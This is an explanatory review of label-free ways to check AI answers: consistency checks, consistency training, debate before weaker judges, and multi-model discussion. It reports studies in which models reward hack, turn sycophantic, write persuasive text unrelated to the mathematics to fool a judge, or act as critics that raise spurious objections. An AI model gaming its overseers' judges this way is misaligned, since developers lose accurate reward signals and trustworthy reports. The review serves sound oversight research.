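Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level and rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Their checks need only a beginner's knowledge of chess. If a player has just one legal move, the position should have the same rating before and after that move. Rotating a board without pawns or castling shouldn't change the rating either.

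| Check | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | Changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, the engine recommended a move that reduced its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%. Letting the engine search eight times as much reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random search did, so a low failure rate partly reflects how hard the testers looked.

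They found the same dependence on search in a small model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact rarely changed its verdict, but paraphrasing the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts.

In another legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. The researchers also made ten altered versions of each suspect's criminal record, some better and some worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Hardly anyone would defend granting bail because of an extra crime, even though people may disagree about who deserves it.

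Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to how few details each record contains, which makes it easy for a model to apply a simple rule. A rule such as refusing bail to anyone with two previous crimes would never fail this test, even if it were unfair.

### How well consistency tracks accuracy

Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now long outdated. GPT-4's forecasts were seriously inconsistent in 10.9% of negation pairs and 58.8% of conditional-probability tests. The questions were about events years away, so nobody could yet compare these failures with the forecasts' accuracy.

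Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using events that had already happened but were too recent to be in the models' training data. They built forecasters from eight language models. They took 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 from news articles, and turned them into related sets for ten checks.

They measured inconsistency by a bettor's guaranteed profit, assuming that the forecaster's prices move as the bettor trades. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its negation q, the profit is

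−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

For probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50, the profit is about 0.01 instead of 0.10, because each trade makes the next one less favourable. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.10 away from 1, but the profit is about 0.06, because the measure gives more weight to errors near certainty. If a profit of 0.01 or more counts as a failure, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on the website questions.

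The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Measure | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

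The combined checks were only slightly more informative than an ordinary exam unrelated to forecasting. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical error, did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Conditional probability was the best single check, which fits the fact that it is harder to pass with trivial answers. But Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations are also across forecasters, so they can help someone choose between two models but not decide whether to believe a particular forecast.

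The same limit applies to tests of AI judges, models used to pick the better of two answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, assessed 13 judges without human labels. They generated six answers to each of 650 questions and had each judge compare every pair in both orders. They calculated how often swapping the two answers changed the verdict, and the minimum number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking. Neither number measures whether the judge preferred the better answer, so a judge that always picked the longer one would get a perfect score on both.

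When all six answers came from the same model and were similar in quality, swapping the answers within a pair changed Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdict on 25% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat's on 44%. Across the 13 judges, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.89 with error rates on two labelled benchmarks, so it was a good guide to which judges were more accurate.

Consistency checks can also show the minimum number of errors a judge must have made. An average of 4.1 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 30 verdicts per question would have to change to produce a coherent ranking. If the answers have a true ranking, at least 14% of its verdicts were wrong, and the real figure could be much higher.

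Feng and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to 20 graduate students and found a 33% inconsistency rate on the similar answers. They conclude that human labels are an unreliable gold standard. But different students judged the two orders, so the figure also includes ordinary disagreement between people.

### Wrong answers that survive rewording

A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how often consistent answers are wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured this in October with a hidden-key test on finance questions. They took 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, an exam for market technicians, and FinQA, which asks for calculations based on financial tables.

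GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each original question and three variants of it for each of up to ten kinds of change. Some variants reordered the options, relabelled them or reworded the wrong ones. Others paraphrased the question, translated it, negated it or swapped symmetrical conditions within it. The rest added true background or irrelevant text, or repeated the question with a different instruction about how to reason. Other models wrote and checked the variants.

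Each observation covers one question under one kind of rewording, and there were 23,170 in total. The consistency score is 1 − H / log n, where H is the entropy of the n answers, usually one to the original and three to the variants. The table splits the observations at a score of 0.80:

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.80 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

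Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, with the share ranging from 48% on the easier CFA exam to 83% on FinQA. Inconsistency was still a strong warning, because the odds of error were 8.2 times as high among inconsistent answers. Most errors were consistent because the consistent group was almost nine times as large. Discarding every inconsistent answer would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors would remain.

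The researchers report that 77.7% of the consistent errors had the same wrong answer across all variants. That is 942 errors, exactly the number of consistent errors in the three multiple-choice sets. The other 271 therefore seem to be the FinQA errors, where a model can write the same number in different ways. If so, all the consistent errors on multiple-choice questions had identical answers across variants.

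This is unsurprising given the formula. If one of four multiple-choice answers differs from the rest, the score drops to 0.59, so all four must agree to reach 0.80. Four multiple-choice answers also can't score between 0.60 and 1.00. This weakens the paper's argument that the problem must be structural because raising the threshold across that range barely changes the number of consistent errors.

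Consulting a second model often didn't help to expose errors. Among 4,264 items that both model families answered, they shared 159 consistent errors. A user who consulted both models on one of those 159 items would have seen two consistent models and no sign of a problem. The paper calculates that independent mistakes would produce 44.92 shared errors, so the observed count is 3.54 times as high. Some excess is expected because certain questions are hard for every model, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error. The items also come from only 800 questions, so they are far from independent.

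### Deciding which answer to change

When a check finds a contradiction, someone has to decide how to resolve it. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote, but a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both forecasts to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct.

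Taken together, the two forecasts get closer to the truth in both cases. The sum of their squared errors falls from 0.02 to 0.005 in the first case and from 0.04 to 0.025 in the second. When the rule is monotonicity or that probabilities must add up to 1, the smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent can never increase this sum, because the true probabilities obey the same rule. But the first forecast on its own can still become less accurate.

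Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to correct GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 questions. They generated related questions for the checks but calculated the Brier score only on the original ones. A negative change in the Brier score means greater accuracy.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Reduction in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts, without training it | +3.98% | 100% |
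| Make the smallest change | −2.79% | 100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same event | −6.57% | 42–53% |
| Train a model on consistency and real outcomes | −9.32% | 83–86% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were the least accurate of the four. The best method was trained on the outcomes of past events, so it is not label-free. It also relied on the written reasoning behind each forecast, and without that reasoning the improvement was only 2.67%.

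Choosing which answer to change is harder when no outcome will ever show which one was right. The company could ask a model about each clause of its agreement separately or about the whole document at once, and the answers might conflict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 57 rules for AI behaviour, simplified from an OpenAI document. If a judge finds that a conversation breaks any one rule, it should also find that the conversation breaks the set of rules.

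For six judges, verdicts based on a single rule conflicted with verdicts based on all 57 rules in roughly 40% to 80% of 500 conversations. Judges were almost always more lenient when they saw the full set. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally considered safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

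The leniency might be a mistake, but so might the separate verdicts, since lawyers often interpret one provision in light of others. Asking separate questions also produces more false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags each rule 1% of the time, independently, will flag at least one of 57 rules in 44% of harmless conversations.

Liao and colleagues trained one judge to match its verdicts on the full set to its separate verdicts, which reduced the conflict rate from 70.9% to 37.5%. They say training it in the opposite direction would be equally valid. Training in either direction would improve consistency, so the improvement can't show which interpretation is right.

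### Training a model to pass the checks

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models for consistency directly. A simple reward would be 0 if the answers to related questions are consistent and −1 if they aren't. They point out that checking whether two answers agree is often easier than finding the right one. But they acknowledge that a model could earn the full reward with trivial answers, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they recommend combining consistency with other training signals.

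In early experiments, making a model more consistent on one check didn't necessarily make it more consistent on others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Serious negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

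Consistency training can also strengthen a fault that is already consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One kind trains a model to have similar activations whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong answer. In 20 runs on models trained to reward hack, it reduced reward hacking every time, by an average of 55.2 percentage points. But it increased sycophancy, in this case confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, by an average of 18.8 points, and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs.

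Africa and Mani argue that this happened because reward hacking took many forms, while sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise. Consistency training tends to remove behaviour that varies and reinforce behaviour that doesn't, much as voting favours the most common answer.

In a control experiment, training models on single answers they had generated, with no selection for consistency, also reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Some of the reduction in reward hacking attributed to consistency may therefore come just from retraining a model on its own output.

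The researchers had induced all of these faults artificially. The increase in sycophancy depended on the starting model. It averaged 19.8 points for Llama models trained only to predict text, but was close to zero for versions already trained to follow instructions.

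## Debate before a weaker judge

When a consistency check finds a contradiction, someone still has to decide which answer is wrong. In debate, a judge makes that decision after hearing two advocates who have a reason to expose each other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

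### The rules

Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then decides who won, perhaps following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and training teaches each copy to win as often as possible. After training, users need only the opening answer, because the purpose of the debate is to shape that answer.

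In the company's case, one debater could cite the permission on page 3 and the other the exception on page 31, so the judge would only have to compare two passages. A debater that expects its opponent to cite the exception does better by answering no from the start. Both debaters may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. Irving and colleagues hoped that both would learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

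Debates can be short because they follow one line of argument. A debater who abandons a point and switches to another loses. Exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's points is enough to win, however good the other points are. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may find this unintuitive and might still side with a debater who made one moving point and one misleading one.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

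Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q, where 1 means yes. The table shows how the same judge can settle harder questions by hearing more:

| What the judge hears | Yes wins if | In the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) = 1 | The judge already knows the answer |
| One argument, x | Some x makes H(q, x) = 1 | Some passage seems to permit copying |
| An argument x and a reply y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Some passage permits copying, and no other passage overrides it |

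Each extra turn in the debate adds another "some" or "every". Irving and colleagues used a standard result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, to show that a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomical amount of time.

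One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are 78,500. She has to split her total, and says 41,538 are below 500,000 and 36,962 are above it. Because the total is wrong, at least one part must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks the upper half. Alice then splits that half. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If Alice had given the right total and split it correctly, Bob would have had no wrong half to pick.

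Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and tested the idea only on pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network that saw six pixels per picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, which gave the honest one a large advantage.

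The proposal assumes that the judge can settle the last small step correctly and that refuting a lie is no harder than telling one. Irving and colleagues made the second assumption central to their case and said that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob can identify the half with the wrong count only if he can count the primes in it himself. A real debater might know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it.

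*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two huge primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She splits the smaller numbers into intervals and says that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows a factor exists, but no known method can find one in a reasonable time. Bob therefore has to guess an interval, Alice splits it again, and he will almost certainly end up at a number that isn't a factor. The judge checks only that number and finds that Alice was right about it.

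An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose without prompting in earlier experiments. A debater could make a similar argument about a contract by splitting a wrong reading into dozens of plausible-looking claims about definitions and cross-references.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offered an earlier solution that lets an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could check, which loses much of the benefit of examining only one line of it.

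#### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the opponent has to do. A prover answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. An estimator assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high, too low or about right. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach a step that a human can judge. The prover gains only if it correctly identifies the direction of an error, and it gains more when the error is larger.

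Suppose that exactly one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each one a 99% chance of being true, and a 0% chance that all 100 are true. If the prover picks one at random and challenges the 99% as too low, the prover gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average gain of zero. The estimator can therefore reject the argument without finding the flaw.

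Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this against any dishonest prover, using an amount of computation tied to the prover's own. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only under two conditions:

- **Provability:** the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up.
- **Stability:** small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number.

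If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, for example, the conclusion that most studies support it is stable with ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails is much more fragile, with ρ = 100. Many legal arguments are like this because one exception can override everything else. The protocol rejects an argument if the prover can't find a stable version, even if the conclusion is true, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake.

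The estimator also needs a lot of computation, which grows in proportion to 2^(3q)/η², among other factors, where q is the number of subclaims at each step and η is the error that the designers tolerate. For ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion. The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1/4,096. The error η must be smaller than that, or it could hide the payoff, so 1/η² is more than 16 million.

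#### Reading success from the payoff

The theorem has an unusual consequence for a developer without labels. If V is the prover's average payoff and the estimator plays well enough, then

share of correct answers ≥ ρ^(d+1) × (V − η).

If V is 98% and η is 1% of 1/ρ^(d+1), at least 97% of the answers are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers could tell from the payoff whether training had succeeded.

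But "correct" here means matching the human judgements at the last step of the argument, which the theory treats as the truth. If the judges share a misconception about that step, it counts as the right answer under the theorem. The developer would also need to know that the estimator was playing well enough, because a weak estimator would raise the prover's payoff just as honest answers would.

An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. Evidence from trained models is also discouraging so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test of the protocol with language models trained by reinforcement learning. They describe the outcome as misaligned incentives, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

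### Consultancy and the judge's prior beliefs

Researchers test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes consultancy as a stand-in for training on human feedback. In the usual version, the consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises experiments in which judges were less accurate under this version than under debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

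Debate can still fail if the judge has already decided. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't to rebut it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in October in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. A general misconception about a topic made the false statement more tempting. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept a false claim about how the US government treated them.

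About half the participants had the right general belief about their topic and half had the wrong one. In the main debate condition, each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The copies wrote their turns at the same time, because earlier work found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

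The researchers analysed 507 human judgements across five experiments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant gain, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.25% before and 48.75% after.

The experiment is better evidence that debate can weaken mistaken beliefs than that it leads people to the truth. The percentages fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Because these judges started below 50%, they could have improved by ignoring the debate and tossing a coin, which would give at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time.

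Judges' stated confidence was a partial guide to which verdicts to trust. Among judges who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident.

Irving and colleagues had suggested using several judges to reduce belief bias. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of human judges, giving more weight to confident ones, and the accuracy of the combined verdicts rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

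#### Mixed results for AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges, some of which they instructed to hold the right or wrong general belief. The table gives accuracy before and after debate:

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 17% → 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 13% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 4% → 20% |

Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate when it had no assigned belief, but the same arguments made it less accurate when it started from the wrong belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth but still chose the wrong statement four times out of five. For Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, debate lowered accuracy from 72% to 48% even without an assigned belief, which is about as accurate as guessing.

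The assigned beliefs are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The judges had instructions to answer from a given point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and some may have put more weight on the first instruction. Most of the larger models had probably also learned the facts in training, leaving debate little to add. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

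### Using a critic to label answers

A developer can use debate to label a model's answers as right or wrong, then use the labels as rewards. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A proposer gave an answer and defended it, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct.

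The study compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than making a consultant argue for an answer it would reject. The judge could also see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments, where only the debaters could read the text, some of debate's advantage may have come from quoting the right passages rather than from better checking.

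They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, first under consultancy and then under debate:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Verdicts with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
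| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong answers. The share they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected barely changed. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer the more harmful error in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Consultancy made judges more likely to agree with the proposer in general.

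The critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, so a critic's approval is weaker evidence than a specific objection that the judge can check. A critic also can't point out an error it shares with the proposer.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairs with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to test the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held for the last two pairs. This explanation fits the data, but with only five pairs it is still a hypothesis. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the work that adds mathematics problems, describes the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

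A developer without labels could read the transcripts to see whether the judge was checking anything, but would need labels to find out whether the critic was better than the judge. The later rounds mattered little. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic's opening statement alone produced the same verdict as a full debate at least 94% of the time.

### Training a model to win

Judging is harder when debaters learn from the judge's verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. It used multiple-choice reading questions and assigned the debaters wrong answers half the time. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues asked in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* whether debate can also make the model itself more accurate and keep it accurate.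 RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses a model's verdicts as rewards.

They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the larger model could at the start, but the larger model soon overtook it during training.

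In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, the same model played both the generator, which wrote the solution, and a critic, which read it and wrote a critique for the judge. The judge voted eight times. If six votes accepted the solution, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalized longer ones. They used the answer key only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that used it for the rewards.

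| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training with true labels, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points. The results combine three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true labels. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had a higher peak than the baseline at 99.87%, but say this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

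The larger difference came after the peak. The baseline's accuracy declined as training continued, while debate's stayed close to its highest level.

#### Measuring the judge's decline

To see whether the generator was exploiting the judge, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the answer key:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

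The judge accepts TP right solutions and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong solutions and FN right ones. The value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of these and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.58. If the judge later accepts 73 right solutions and 20 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.29. The average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.93, even though the generator is no better at maths.

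The baseline's reward rose while the judge's MCC fell steadily, because the model learned to write persuasive text unrelated to the mathematics. Under debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Late in training, the generator still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the baseline's most blatant tricks.

Some of debate's stability might come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. This might have only delayed reward hacking rather than prevented it. But debate reached a higher peak, and both players seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the training steps, with no collapse afterwards.

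#### Critics that exploit the judge

The word limit was essential. In early runs without it, critiques became much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

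The critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, so it had a reason to object to everything. Irving and colleagues had wanted a game in which nobody has to lie. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also made trivial complaints about the wording of the problem.

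In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used true labels to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The critic got better at this only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind.

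They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Both players then relied more on bluster, and critics often made false claims about the solution. Letting the generator answer the critique kept the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but they measured single verdicts rather than the effects of training.

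Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also used reinforcement learning to train debaters on maths problems before a weaker judge. The generator's accuracy rose too, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues suspect the problems were too easy for the model, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning. The rules may also matter, since both games rewarded the critic for getting solutions rejected, and Kenton and colleagues needed a word limit to stop their critic from dominating the debate.

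### What an observer without the answer key would have seen

In the baseline run, an observer would have seen the reward climb steadily and might have kept training well past the best point. The reward also rose under debate, though less, so an observer can't tell from an increase alone whether a model is learning maths or learning to persuade. In the runs by Wells and colleagues, critics persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions, which lowers the generator's reward, so an observer could have mistaken an improving model for a failing one.

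Rewards on new problems would not have settled the question either. For models trained on the judge's verdicts, the reward on held-out problems stayed close to the reward on training problems, while the gap was much larger for the model trained with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. The small gap, normally a reassuring sign, may therefore mean that the model has found a trick that works on every problem.

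The transcripts contained better clues. In the baseline, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and the solutions contained irrelevant persuasion that any reader would have noticed. In the runs without a word limit, the signs of trouble were longer critiques and a critic that almost always won. But these signs can mislead. With the weakened judge, replies got shorter in every version of the game, including the one where accuracy held up best. A critic might also win nearly every time because nearly every solution is wrong.

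Irving and colleagues proposed two checks that need no labels. One is to ask the judge for its opinion after each statement, because if that opinion is still swinging at the end, the debate hasn't settled the question. The other is to see whether the player who speaks first or second wins too often. Both can expose a debate that isn't working, but a debate could easily pass them if its judge firmly held a mistaken belief. When Carro and colleagues assigned GPT-5.2 the wrong belief, debate made it choose the false statement more often, which could have happened without its opinion swinging.

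## Group discussion that ends in agreement

In group discussion, several models answer a question independently, read one another's answers and usually some of the reasoning, and then answer again. After one or more rounds, the software takes a vote. Papers often call this multi-agent debate, but in a debate each side has a reason to find fault with the other, whereas here no model has to disagree and no separate judge picks a winner. The signal is unanimity, so an answer that every model ends up giving looks well supported.

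### How a split becomes unanimous

Suppose the company asks three models whether its contract permits copying. Two cite the permission on page 3 and answer yes. The third answers no because of an exception on page 31. After reading the other answers, the third model switches to yes because it is outnumbered. The vote is now 3–0, although no model has found anything new in the contract.

The later vote carries less information than the earlier one. Assume that each model is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that a model in the minority always joins the majority after one exchange:

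| Vote | Share of questions | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, 3–0 | 37% | 93% |
| First answers, 2–1 | 63% | 70% |
| After the exchange, 3–0 | 100% | 78% |

Discussion doesn't change the winning answer on any question, so overall accuracy is 78% before and after. But a user who sees the answers from before the discussion could trust the unanimous ones and check the rest, which isn't possible from the final vote alone.

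Real models follow the majority less reliably. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, each in discussions among three copies of itself. When the copies initially split 2–1 and were unanimous after three rounds, they agreed on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

The formula 3/(1 + 2ρ) estimates how many independent voters three copies are equivalent to, where ρ is the correlation between one copy being right and another being right. After twelve rounds of discussion on questions that had initially divided them, three copies were equivalent to an estimated 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. Copies that reconsidered equally often without seeing each other's answers were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10.

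### When every wrong verdict is unanimous

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tested what discussion does to later checks. Seven different models judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then in three rounds of discussion. In each round, a judge saw the other six verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. Running each program through a full set of tests provided the answer key. The table covers the 291 programs, out of 600, on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round:

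| | First answers | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| Majority is right | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Wrong majorities | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong majorities that were unanimous | 8 | 22 |

Most of the change came in the first round, which raised unanimity to 95.2%. Before discussion, 16 of the 24 errors came with a split vote, which could have warned a user, but by the third round the vote was unanimous on every error.

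Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the test cases. With seven votes, one replacement can change the outcome only if the vote is 4–3. Replacing each judge in turn gave 2,037 trials per round. The replacements changed eight outcomes on the first answers, all from wrong to right, and none after any round of discussion. The eight corrections involved only two programs, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for a large benefit.

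Letting the partial test overrule the whole panel did not solve the problem. When Shu allowed this only on close votes, every change before discussion was a correction, but after discussion no close votes remained. When the test could overrule any vote, only one in three changes after discussion was a correction.

To find out why the judges converged, Shu repeated the first round under different conditions, on 280 programs:

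| What the judges received before answering again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First answers) | 43% |
| Only a request to take a second look | 84% |
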